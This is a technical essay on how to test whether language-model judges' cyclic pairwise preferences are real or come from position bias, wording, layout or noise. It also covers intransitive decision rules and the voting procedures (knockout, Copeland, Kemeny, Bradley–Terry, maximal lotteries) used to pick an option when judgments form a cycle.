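If a model genuinely prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it should pick B, C and A respectively when asked which option in each pair is worse. If its answers to these negated questions give a ranking instead, the cycle depends on the wording. If they give the cycle in reverse, the model is probably choosing by position or overlooking the negation.

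The evaluator should word the negated question so that it doesn't encourage agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that "Is it not correct that …?" can do this, and uses "Is it false that …?" instead. For ballots, "Which of these two do fewer people prefer?" is an exact opposite of the majority question and avoids the word "not". "Which is worse for the group?" would again leave the standard unspecified.

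### Wording, labels and layout

Judges can give different answers when an instruction is reworded but keeps its meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items, showing each judge every item under two wordings of the instruction. They also repeated the prompts unchanged to measure noise. Rewording reduced agreement by 4.5 percentage points more than repetition did when judges chose between two responses, and by 3.4 points more when they chose between two passages. This extra loss was 18.1 points when judges rated a summary from one to five, but 7.4 points when the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low.

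Pairwise choices are therefore fairly robust to wording, though this varies greatly between models. On the choice between responses, the loss was 13.1 points for Llama 4 Scout and 0.4 for Gemma 4 31B. The study included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions required the same judgment. Bellibatlu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Yagubyan asked each question fifty times. Equivalent wordings changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, so repeating the question does not remove the effect of wording.

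If a model's choices form a cycle under one wording but a ranking under an equivalent one, the cycle is a wording effect. Both wordings need enough repeats to rule out noise.

If a model adds a fixed bonus to any venue named "A", each venue still has one score, so the bonus can change the ranking but cannot create a cycle. Position bias can create cycles because its bonus moves from one option to another between questions. The label swap described earlier is therefore more useful for explaining a missed Condorcet winner than for explaining a cycle.

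Names that carry a reputation can also affect choices. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with the names of famous and less capable models, three of eight typed decision models showed a clear bias, but none of the five language models from 2026 did.

The effect of layout is harder to dismiss. Lukassen and colleagues gave the typed decision models the same text in three formats, and changing the format altered about 5% of verdicts. Clef Flash changed over 9% of its verdicts, although it never changed one when they repeated a prompt in the same format. An evaluator can show the same ballots as a table and as sentences, and also shuffle the order of the voters. If the cycle appears in only one of the two formats, the layout matters. The tally question described earlier then shows whether the model misread the ballots in that format.

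### Reasons and earlier answers

Liu and colleagues found that models were less consistent when asked to give reasons before answering. The share of groups of five that were free of cycles fell in 29 of 30 combinations of model and task and did not change in the other. For Mistral 7B on summaries, it fell from 95.1% to 64.7%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models apply a different standard each time they write out their reasons. Alternatively, reasoning may weaken a position bias that had made the answers look transitive. Mistral's choices became slightly less dependent on order as its cycles increased, and Xu and colleagues saw the same combination in GPT-4-Turbo. But reasoning does not always weaken position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cases of extreme position bias when judges answered without reasoning.

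Ballots may give a different result, because a model can use its reasoning to count them. If a cycle disappears when the model reasons first, it probably came from a failure to count. If a cycle appears only with reasoning, the evaluator should repeat the questions before attributing the cycle to the model's reasoning, since longer answers allow more random variation.

Putting all the questions in one conversation can hide a cycle. Suppose that in separate conversations a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In a shared conversation, it may change its last answer to fit the first two. If the last question is about C and A, the answers form the ranking A, B, C. If it is about A and B, they form B, C, A. If it is about B and C, they form C, A, B. The answers within each conversation are transitive, but the winner depends on which question came last. An evaluator can detect this by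 varying the order of the questions.

Sending questions together is sometimes harmless. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) added up to 128 other questions to a call to Jev, a typed decision model, and found almost no change in its answer to the original question. But when Bellibatlu and colleagues sent items to Claude Haiku 4.5 in batches of fifty through an agent program, the model's agreement with itself on summary ratings fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The program also did not expose the temperature setting, so batching may not be the only cause.

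### Adding a third option

A third option can influence the choice between two others even if it has no chance of being chosen. For example, shoppers may become more likely to choose a product when a shop adds a slightly worse version of it, known as a decoy.

Rajput and colleagues looked for such effects in 299,463 calls to Jev. The model had to assign a text to a category, such as the type of banking request it contained. They first offered the right category and the strongest wrong one, then added a third and measured how much the odds between the original two changed. They ran each set of options twice to estimate the noise, which they then subtracted.

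Every kind of added category changed the odds between the right and wrong answers. Even an unrelated category that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed them enough to turn an even split into about 55 to 45. A category similar to the wrong answer mostly took support from that answer, the reverse of the decoy effect in shoppers. A paraphrase of the wrong answer, for example, would turn an even split into 59 to 41 in favour of the right one. The effect remained when neutral labels replaced the category names and the names were moved into descriptions.

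Jev was still more stable than a small language model that read all the options in its prompt. In that model, adding one option typically shifted the odds enough to turn an even split into one between 67 to 33 and 75 to 25.

Shifts like these can create a cycle if the prompt for each pair also shows the remaining option. The model might choose A over B when C is present, B over C when A is present, and C over A when B is present. If the cycle disappears when the evaluator removes the third option from both the question and the ballots, then showing that option caused it; otherwise, the cycle must have another cause.

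Some evaluators will also want to compare pairwise answers with a choice from the full list, which is also subject to position bias. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models chose among three products, and being first in the list lowered a product's chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points. Each option therefore has to appear in every position before the evaluator can attribute a change in the model's choice to the addition of a third option.

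### What a disappearing cycle proves

Asking in both orders doubles the number of answers, which by itself removes some cycles caused by noise. A cycle that disappears when the evaluator does this may therefore not have come from presentation. A fair comparison collects the same number of answers in one order as in both orders combined.

Recording a pair as a tie when the model's choice reverses with the order can also erase a cycle that order did not cause. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time when A comes first and 30% of the time when B comes first, and the same pattern holds for B over C and C over A. Its most common answer is always the first option, so all three pairs become ties. But averaged over both orders, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each. If position bias were the only influence, each average would be 50%. A cycle can therefore be attributed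 to order only if it disappears from the averages too.

A cycle that persists under balanced orders may still depend on something the evaluator kept constant. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose the premium product 248% more often when the prompt described the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase, and 36% more often when it mentioned payment by gift card instead of from a checking account. If every question about the team's venues called the event a celebration, swapping the order of the venues would not remove that influence. The evaluator can say only that the cycle does not depend on the features they varied.

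### A crossed design

An evaluator can separate these effects by testing every order with every wording and repeating each combination. Five options make ten pairs, so two orders, three wordings and nine repeats require 10 × 2 × 3 × 9 = 540 calls, each in a new conversation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used a simpler version with one wording and had two judges compare a pair of answers to each of 80 prompts ten times in each order.

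The 540 answers form 60 groups of nine, one for each combination of pair, order and wording. At the 20% error rate considered earlier, about one of the 60 majorities will be wrong by chance, so a single unexpected majority is weak evidence that order or wording has an effect.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A cycle appears in some orders, but the averages over both orders fit a ranking | Position bias |
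| The averages form a cycle under one wording and fit a ranking under the other two | Wording |
| Each wording gives a ranking, but the combined answers form a cycle | Mixing answers from different wordings |
| The same cycle appears under all three wordings after averaging over order | Neither order nor these wordings |

Position bias is the easiest effect to measure because it shifts answers in the same direction on all ten pairs. A model without it should choose the first option in half of the 540 answers, give or take about 4 percentage points. Wording can shift different pairs in different directions, so the evaluator has to examine each pair separately, with only 18 answers per wording. Two wordings would have to differ by roughly 33 points on a pair for noise to be an unlikely explanation. The design can therefore detect a wording that reverses a clear choice, but it will miss many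 smaller shifts.

Adding two layouts and two sets of labels would raise the total to 2,160 calls. A study can use fewer calls by first collecting one answer for each of the 60 combinations and then retesting any cycle that appears. Testing the cycle's three pairs with nine repeats takes 162 more calls. The retest must use new answers because a cycle found in the first round may have arisen by chance.

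Cost is rarely an obstacle at this scale. Lukassen and colleagues paid $2.59 per thousand judgments by GPT-6.1 Sol, including short explanations. At that price, all 540 calls would cost about $1.40.

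## Finding a stable rule that produces cycles

Some cycles may persist across repeated sampling and changes of order and wording. A model would produce such a cycle if it followed a fixed intransitive rule. A rule that gives each option one score and picks the higher score cannot be intransitive, because scores can't form a cycle. An intransitive rule therefore has to treat an option differently depending on what it is compared with.

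### A threshold rule on ten ballots

Suppose ten people rate the options X, Y and Z from 1 to 5. The table lists the people in the same order in each row.

| Option | Ratings | Mean | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Y | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Z | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 3 |

A model picks the option with the higher mean rating if the means differ by at least 0.5. Otherwise it picks the option with the higher minimum rating, which protects whoever is least satisfied. The rule seems sensible because one person can move a mean by 0.3 by changing a rating from 1 to 4.

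The means of X and Y differ by 0.3, so the model picks Y over X. The means of Y and Z also differ by 0.3, so it picks Z over Y. But the means of X and Z differ by 0.6, so it picks X over Z. These choices form a cycle, and repeating the comparisons will not remove it.

The ballots contain no such cycle. Among the people who aren't indifferent, X beats Y by 3 to 1 and Z by 5 to 1, and Y beats Z by 4 to 1. X is therefore the Condorcet winner, but the model chooses Y over it.

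The rule can produce a cycle in only one direction. The reverse cycle would require the model to pick Z over X, which it does only if their means differ by less than 0.5. Because Y's mean lies between theirs, the minimum would then decide all three pairs and produce a ranking. The cycle also depends on the size of the threshold. At 0.3 or less, the means decide every pair and the ranking is X, Y, Z. Above 0.6, the minimum decides every pair and the ranking is Z, Y, X.

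### Cycles in people's choices

A person might have cyclic preferences for good reasons. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge options by several criteria will sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For example, someone who picks whichever of two venues is better on at least two of price, distance and size can reproduce Condorcet's cycle, with criteria in place of voters.

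*Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models' benchmark results. It compares two models by majority vote among three measures, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and a measure abstains if the models' scores are nearly equal. Cycles were widespread when the measures combined accuracy with efficiency. But the search covered every set of three from six measures, and an exam subject counted as cyclic if it had a single cycle. The result shows that such cycles are easy to find, but not that three measures chosen in advance would usually produce one.

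May also cited circular preferences observed in experiments. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) lists May's experiment among several that found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky thought such experiments were unlikely to find stable cycles unless experimenters selected the options using a theory of how people choose.

Tversky's own theory was a threshold rule, which he called a *lexicographic semiorder*. He offered students five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step down in the prize raised the chance of winning by 1/24. The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a sector of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to see. He predicted that some students would choose the gamble with the larger prize when the two were next to each other in the series, and the one with the better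 chance when they were far apart.

The eight students he had selected for the main experiment mostly behaved this way. One chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time between each pair of neighbours, but only 15% of the time between the two extremes. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and five did so to a statistically significant degree. A test of the threshold rule rejected it for only one student.

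These results do not rule out mixtures of rankings, as Regenwetter and colleagues later pointed out. For the student just described, the probabilities around the cycle of five gambles add up to 4.1. A mixture allows at most 4, because any ranking contradicts at least one of the five choices. With 20 answers per pair, an excess of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

Tversky's second experiment is a better model for testing a rule. He asked 36 students to choose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Fifteen tended to follow intellectual ability when the applicants differed a lot on it, and the other scores when they differed little. Tversky estimated the difference at which each of these students switched, designed new applicants around that threshold, and tested the students again about two weeks later. Their choices were intransitive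 in 30.7% of the groups of three applicants. The threshold rule predicted 30.2%, and the closest pattern that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9%.

Both experiments used people whom Tversky had selected for their tendency to choose this way, so they don't show that the rule is common. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of threshold rules for gambles and found few people whose choices fitted any of the rules. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, describe Tversky's conclusion as controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order.

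### Other rules that can cycle

A rule with *shifting weights* scores each option on several features but weights them differently from pair to pair. Suppose a model scores each option by its mean rating plus *w* times its minimum rating. On the ten ballots, any fixed *w* gives a ranking, or a three-way tie if *w* is 0.3. But if the model uses a *w* above 0.3 for X against Y and Y against Z, and below 0.3 for X against Z, it produces the same cycle as the threshold rule, so these ballots alone cannot distinguish the two rules.

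A model might instead compare two options person by person and side with whoever has the strongest preference. Suppose five people rate the options as follows.

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The largest difference between A and B is the first person's 4 points in favour of A. For B and C it is the second person's 4 points in favour of B, and for C and A it is the third person's 4 points in favour of C. The model therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A. It picks C over A because the third person's strong preference outweighs those of the other four, even though A has the highest total and is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1.

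Tversky proved a theorem that explains why such rules are prone to cycles. In his *additive difference model*, the chooser takes the difference between two options on each attribute, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. A is preferred to B if

φ₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + φ₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + … + φₙ(*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ) > 0,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the values of A and B on attribute *i*, and φᵢ determines how much a difference of a given size counts. Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and treats gains and losses symmetrically. With three or more attributes, the model is always transitive only if every φᵢ is a straight line, so that a difference twice as large counts exactly twice as much.

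On ballots, each person takes the place of an attribute. The theorem then means that, for three or more people, the only rules of this form that never produce cycles are those that add up ratings, perhaps with fixed weights for different people. If large differences count more than proportionally, one strong preference can create a cycle, as in the five-person example. Cubing each difference before adding produces the same cycle in that example. If small differences count almost as much as large ones, the rule behaves more like majority voting and can produce Condorcet's cycle.

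The layout of the ballots may influence which kind of rule a model follows. Tversky argued that people are more likely to score options separately when they see them one at a time, and to compare differences when they see one attribute at a time. Listing the ratings by venue would then encourage adding them up, while listing them by person would encourage comparing venues one person at a time. If language models respond the same way, cycles from strong individual preferences should be more common when the ratings are listed by person.

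A model might also ignore who gave which rating, compare every rating of A with every rating of B, and choose the option that is higher more often. Suppose three people rate the options on a ten-point scale, and A receives 2, 4 and 9, B receives 1, 6 and 8, and C receives 3, 5 and 7. A beats B in five of the nine comparisons, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five, which makes a cycle. This cycle can occur even when the ballots have a Condorcet winner. If the first person rates A, B and C at 4, 6 and 3, the second at 9, 8 and 7, and the third at 2, 1 and 5, A wins a majority vote against each rival by 2 to 1.

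People sometimes show cycles of this kind. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around the fact that "more likely to pay out more" is not always transitive. For some of these lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of choices, even after they considered explanations based on noisy transitive preferences.

### Predicting cycles on new ballots

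A rule that an evaluator invents after seeing a cycle is weak evidence, because some rule will fit almost any set of answers. The evaluator should use one set of ballots to choose the rule and estimate its threshold, then predict which new ballots will produce cycles and in which direction. The new ballots should have different names and labels, and the presentation controls described earlier still apply.

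The predictions should also include ballots on which the cycle disappears. In the ten-person example, suppose the first person rates Z 5 instead of 3. Nobody's ranking changes, so every majority stays the same. But Z's mean rises to 3.6, only 0.4 below X's, so the threshold rule now picks Z over X and ranks the options Z, Y, X. A model that counts how many people prefer each option should not change its answer.

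The evaluator can distinguish a threshold from shifting weights by varying the gap between the minimum ratings. Under the threshold rule, the model switches to the option with the higher mean when the gap between the means reaches 0.5, whether the minimum ratings differ by 1 point or by 3. If the model instead weighs the minimum against the mean, a larger advantage on the minimum should offset a larger gap in the means. A model that follows the strongest preference is easier to detect. On the original ten ballots, it would pick X over Y because the second person's 2-point preference for X is the largest difference.

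The most serious alternative explanation for the cycles is a transitive rule with noise. On the ten ballots, a model that adds 0.3 times the minimum to the mean gives all three options 4.3 points, so it chooses between each pair at random with equal odds and produces the predicted cycle one time in eight. In five such tests, it would produce all five predicted cycles about once in 33,000 tries, however often the evaluator repeated each question. A threshold rule with a 20% error rate would produce all five about three times in four if the evaluator took the majority of nine answers per pair. The threshold rule's choices would also be too consistent to come from a mixture of rankings.

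The direction of the cycles alone can mislead an evaluator, because noise can also favor one direction. Tversky argued that random choices would produce equally many violations in both directions, which is true of coin flips but not of noise around a ranking. If a model ranks the options Z, Y, X and errs independently on each pair 10% of the time, it produces the cycle that the threshold rule predicts 8.1% of the time and the reverse cycle 0.9% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to compare how often the cycles occur as well as their direction.

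A model's account of its own reasoning can't replace this test or the earlier ones. Even an explanation that sounds correct is only a hypothesis about the model's other choices. One of Tversky's students accurately described choosing by prize when gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart, but did not think this would lead to cycles. Other participants denied that their choices were intransitive and asked to see the records.

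### Representing cycles with more than one score

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one score, so it cannot represent a stable cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced a *general preference model*, which gives each option a list of numbers instead. In the simplest version, A has the numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂, B has *b*₁ and *b*₂, and the strength of the preference for A over B is

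*s*(A, B) = *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁.

Swapping the options changes only the sign, so *s*(B, A) = −*s*(A, B). A standard formula converts the strength into a probability, and a strength of 0 becomes 50%.

For example, let A be (1, 0), B be (−1, 1) and C be (0, −1). The strength of A over B is 1 × 1 − 0 × (−1) = 1. The strengths of B over C and C over A are also 1, so the model chooses the first option in each pair about 73% of the time. Bradley–Terry is a special case in which the second number is always 1, so the formula reduces to *a*₁ − *b*₁, the difference between two ordinary scores.

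*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a later model that separates the transitive part of a preference from the cyclic part. Suppose the preference strengths among three options are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for C over A. If each strength were just the difference between two options' scores, the three would add up to zero. They add up to 3, and their average, 1, is the cyclic part. Subtracting it from each strength leaves 1, 0 and −1, which are the differences given by scores of 1 for A and 0 for both B and C.

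These models can describe a cycle without explaining it, because they would fit a cycle caused by position bias just as well as one caused by a threshold rule. A stronger test is whether a model trained on some options predicts the cycles among new ones. The model can make such predictions because it computes the numbers for each option from that option's text.

Researchers constructed some of the cycles in the test data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* used a collection of responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For three responses to the same prompt, the preferences might follow honesty on two pairs and helpfulness on the third, with the qualities chosen to produce a cycle. This is an extreme form of shifting weights. There are four sets of these data, with 216 to 363 cases each. Success on them shows that a preference model can learn such cycles, but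 not that people or language models have them.

### Evidence of stable cycles in language models

The most direct test of Tversky's prediction found almost no support for it. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave Tversky's gambles and two similar sets to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used six formats for the numbers, presented each pair in both orders and collected 20 answers per pair in each format. Of the 300 combinations of model, gambles and format, only one gave substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity, and ten gave substantial evidence against a mixture of rankings.

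The one violation of weak stochastic transitivity came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign. That format also accounted for 6 of the 11 failures overall, so it may have contributed. One failure in 300 tests could also be due to chance.

Tversky's participants judged chances from a disc that made small differences hard to see, whereas the models in this experiment read exact numbers. The models also had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether newer models use thresholds on ballots, where they might deliberately treat a small difference as unimportant.

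Stronger evidence of stable cycles comes from *Do large language models rank moral values?*, whose results contain no sampling noise. Reversing the order of the two situations still changed the ranking, or which principles formed a cycle, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. But eight combinations had cycles in both orders, and in four of those, at least one set of three principles formed a cycle both times.

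Two of the four stand out because GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek had a cycle among the same three situations. In the first, a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech; in the second, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog; and in the third, a former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product. Each model had only this one cycle at that severity level, in both orders. There are 35 possible groups of three, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

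The study lists the three principles in the same sequence all four times. If that sequence shows the direction of the cycle, both models judged the interruption worse than the insult, the insult worse than the general's remark, and the general's remark worse than the interruption. The cycle would then remain after averaging over the two presentation orders, so position bias could not explain it.

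The study does not identify a rule that produces the cycle. It used only one wording, and the cycle could consist of three near-ties. Neither model had a cycle among the same three principles at any other severity level, so the cause may lie in these situations rather than in how the models weigh authority, kindness and loyalty. The next step would be to reword the three situations and then write new ones that should cycle under a proposed rule.

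Chawla and colleagues give an example with attributes that are easier to vary. When GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman over the athlete. The model might be comparing age on one pair and profession on another. Chawla and colleagues mention comparing on several dimensions as a possible cause of intransitivity, but they tested only mixtures of rankings. They controlled for wording and order when measuring the model's overall excess of violations, but not for this cycle.

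In other studies, the way options are presented remains a strong competing explanation for cycles, as it was for nearly all the inconsistencies Xu and colleagues found in their closest trio of chatbots. Wang and colleagues report that models with strong position biases were more likely to have cycles. When models chose which question to answer, the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67. Excluding the models with the strongest position biases weakened it to −0.60. On a set of professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

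No published study appears to have identified an intransitive rule in a model's judgments for a group. The closest work compares models' recommendations with known voting rules. Waterschoot and colleagues tested four models. Three produced lists that most resembled a ranking of items by the sum of their ratings, while Gemma 3's lists most resembled a ranking by each item's highest single rating. Both rules give each item one score, so neither can produce a cycle.

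Du's results are closer to shifting weights, since GPT-5.6 Sol favoured the highest total much less on real ratings than on synthetic ones. A model that switched between favouring the highest total and the highest minimum from one pair to the next could produce the cycle in the ten-person example. But Du asked for one recommendation from each set of ratings, so the experiment shows switching only between sets, which cannot create a cycle.

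## Choosing an option when the judgments form a cycle

The simplest way for a group to pick an option using a model's comparisons is a knockout. The model compares two options, the winner meets the next option, and so on until every option has entered. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the option that enters last always wins. Whoever sets the order of entry therefore decides the result, and the group cannot tell from the result that a cycle exists.

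### Entry order and noise

Entry order matters even when the model's most common answers contain no cycle. Suppose that one of five options is the Condorcet winner and that each answer is wrong 10% of the time. If the Condorcet winner enters first, it has to win four comparisons, which happens 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. If it enters last, it has to win only one, which happens 90% of the time. Randomizing the order avoids systematically favouring any option, but because of the wrong answers the Condorcet winner still survives only 75% of the time on average.

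To find a single winner, it is better to use extra calls to repeat the knockout's four questions than to compare every pair. If the model answers each question three times and the majority counts, the error rate per question falls to 2.8%, and the Condorcet winner survives the knockout 92% of the time on average. This takes 12 calls. Comparing all ten pairs once takes 10 calls, but the option with the most wins is then the Condorcet winner only about 77% of the time, assuming the other four options also have a true order and a random draw settles ties.

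A short check after a knockout can reveal a cycle that the knockout alone cannot. An option that beats all the others cannot lose a knockout, so to find out whether one exists, the evaluator only has to compare the knockout's winner with the options it has not yet met. If the winner loses to any of them, no option beats all the others. With *n* options, the knockout takes *n* − 1 comparisons and the check at most *n* − 2 more, so five options need at most seven comparisons.

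### Five procedures on one tournament

If no option beats all the others, the group needs another way to choose. Suppose a model has judged each pair among four options ten times, five times in each order.

| Pair | Answers |
|---|---|
| A and B | A 6, B 4 |
| B and C | B 7, C 3 |
| A and C | C 9, A 1 |
| A and D | A 8, D 2 |
| B and D | B 6, D 4 |
| C and D | D 6, C 4 |

The majority answers contain the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A. D beats only C, but it can still win a knockout. If the options enter in the order A, B, C, D, A beats B, then C beats A, and then D beats C.

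The *Copeland method* counts how many rivals each option beats. A and B beat two each, and C and D beat one each, so A and B tie for first. A Condorcet winner always ranks first without a tie. In a cycle of three options, each has one win, so all three tie.

The *Kemeny method* picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments. Here that ranking is A, B, D, C, which contradicts only the choice of C over A. The method also ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, because moving that option to the top of a ranking can only remove contradictions.

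Taking account of how the answers split can change the result. C beat A by 9 to 1, so reversing that judgment goes against eight more answers than it agrees with. The ranking B, C, A, D reverses two judgments, A over B and D over C, but each was 6 to 4, so together the reversals go against only four more answers than they agree with. B then comes first instead of A. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) weights each judgment by the logarithm of its odds. In the paper's simulations, the ranking that reversed the fewest judgments was not the best weighted ranking in 14.7% of cases with four options and 63.6% with 32.

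Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This hardly matters for a group of a few options, since five options have only 120 possible rankings.

A *Bradley–Terry fit* gives each option one score, chosen so that each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If every pair has the same number of answers, an option with a higher score also has a higher predicted total, so the fit ranks the options by their total wins. In the example, it ranks B first with 17 wins, followed by C with 16, A with 15 and D with 12.

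The fit therefore returns the order B, C, A, D, which hides the cycle. The evidence of the cycle is in the fit's errors, which an evaluator leaves out by publishing only the ranking. The scores imply that the model should choose C over A about 53% of the time, but it did so 90% of the time.

A Bradley–Terry fit can also pass over an option that beats all the others. If a model's answers split in the same proportions as the ballots in the venue example, its majority answers are right on every pair, but the fit puts B above A because the options' win totals are their Borda scores. The method's main advantage is that it can use an incomplete set of comparisons, as long as they link all the options. When Xu and colleagues applied it to round-robin comparisons of chatbots, their ranking moved closer to people's votes.

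The *top cycle* is the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. In the example, the set contains all four options. A set that includes A must include C, which beats A, and then B and D, which beat C. A set that includes any other option must also include A, and therefore all four.

The top cycle contains exactly the options that could win a knockout under some order of entry, so it shows how many options the judgments leave in contention. However, a single answer can change it greatly. If a model's answers fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E except that it chooses E over A, the top cycle contains all five options instead of A alone.

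A *maximal lottery* gives each option a probability instead of choosing one directly. One lottery beats another if the judge, or the group, on average prefers an option drawn from the first to an option drawn from the second. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, and notes that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can compute these lotteries efficiently.

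In the example, the lottery gives A a probability of 2/7, B 4/7, C 1/7 and D zero. A leads B by two answers and trails C by eight, so its average lead against a draw from the lottery is 2 × 4/7 − 8 × 1/7 = 0. B and C also have an average lead of zero, and D loses on average. Some theorists count only which option wins each pair, not the margin, which would give A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents maximal lotteries as a way to avoid breaking cycles arbitrarily. The drawback is that the group has to accept a random choice.

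| Procedure | A Condorcet winner | Result in the example | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | Wins | Depends on the order of entry | *n* − 1 |
| Copeland | Comes first | A and B tie | Every pair |
| Kemeny | Comes first | A if judgments count equally, B if margins count | Every pair |
| Bradley–Terry | Can lose | B | Enough to link all the options |
| Top cycle | Is the only member | All four options | Every pair |
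| Maximal lottery | Has probability 1 | A 29%, B 57%, C 14% | Every pair |

The second column assumes that the model's majority answers are right. "Every pair" means ten comparisons for five options and 4,950 for 100.

### Evidence from search rankings

In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) measured how much the procedure matters when language models rank search results. They had open models compare 100 passages two at a time for relevance to a query. They showed the models each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the answer changed. One version compared every pair and counted wins, with half a point for a tie. Another worked up the list from the bottom, one or more times, comparing neighboring passages and putting the winner in the higher place. Each pass up the list is a knockout in which the passage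 that starts at the top enters last.

Qin and colleagues then reversed the starting list. With the model Flan-UL2, the quality of the top ten results, on a scale where 100 is perfect, stayed at 72.4 when the model compared every pair. It fell from 72.7 to 64.8 with ten passes, and from 57.6 to 26.0 with one pass. A single pass isn't meant to order ten results, so a fairer test of a knockout is the score for first place, which fell from 78.3 to 71.3. But comparing every pair took 9,900 calls per query, while ten passes took fewer than 2,000.

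*LLM-RankFusion* (2024) constructed starting lists to be hard for bubblesort, an algorithm that repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. On these lists, GPT-4's score fell from 72.0 to 39.6 with bubblesort, but only from 73.5 to 72.7 with heapsort, which compares passages in a different sequence. Heapsort also needed fewer comparisons, averaging 973 against bubblesort's 3,574.

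Strict cycles can explain little of bubblesort's collapse. GPT-4 produced an average of only 79 circular triads among 161,700 groups of three passages. In about 4,450 other groups, the inconsistency involved ties. The study recorded a tie when GPT-4's answer changed with the order of the two passages. Bubblesort doesn't swap tied passages, so a series of ties can stop a relevant passage from rising. Position bias therefore probably caused most of the collapse.

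The remedies the study tried fit this explanation. It averaged the model's probabilities over both orders of each pair, added a worked example to the prompt, and used Borda count to merge the rankings from bubblesort and heapsort. The first two steps raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average bubblesort score from 51.8 to 70.6. Merging added little, since heapsort with those two steps scored slightly higher than the merged ranking for six of the nine models.

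### Filtering out cyclic judgments

Recent work tries to remove bad judgments before ranking or training. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected Qwen2.5-Max's comparisons of answers from 14 chatbots. They identified groups of answers linked by cycles, ranked the answers in each group by number of wins, and discarded the judgments that contradicted this ranking, about 20% of the total. They then trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rest.

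They tested the judge on answers from seven other chatbots. On average, 50.5% of the answers belonged to an inconsistent group, compared with 64.3% for a judge trained on all the data. Discarding a random 20% had little effect, so the choice of judgments mattered. But agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The filter made the judge more consistent without making it much more accurate. (These rates are far higher than those for groups of three because they count every answer in an inconsistent group, and ties can link answers into one.)

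*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge's comparisons as the reward for training chatbots. Its method builds an approximate Kemeny ranking, drops the judgments that contradict it, and rewards each answer for its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. A chatbot trained this way scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 51.6% when the reward was the plain win rate. The gain is small, given that scores varied by about one percentage point between runs.

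The same study gives a good reason not to minimise cycles for their own sake. Among four prompts for the judge, the one with the fewest cycles was also the least accurate. It produced cycles in 2.3% of sets of four answers and was 76.8% accurate, while the most accurate prompt produced cycles in 6.7% of sets and was 85.7% accurate. Cautious prompts led the judge to declare more ties, which left fewer judgments that could form a cycle.

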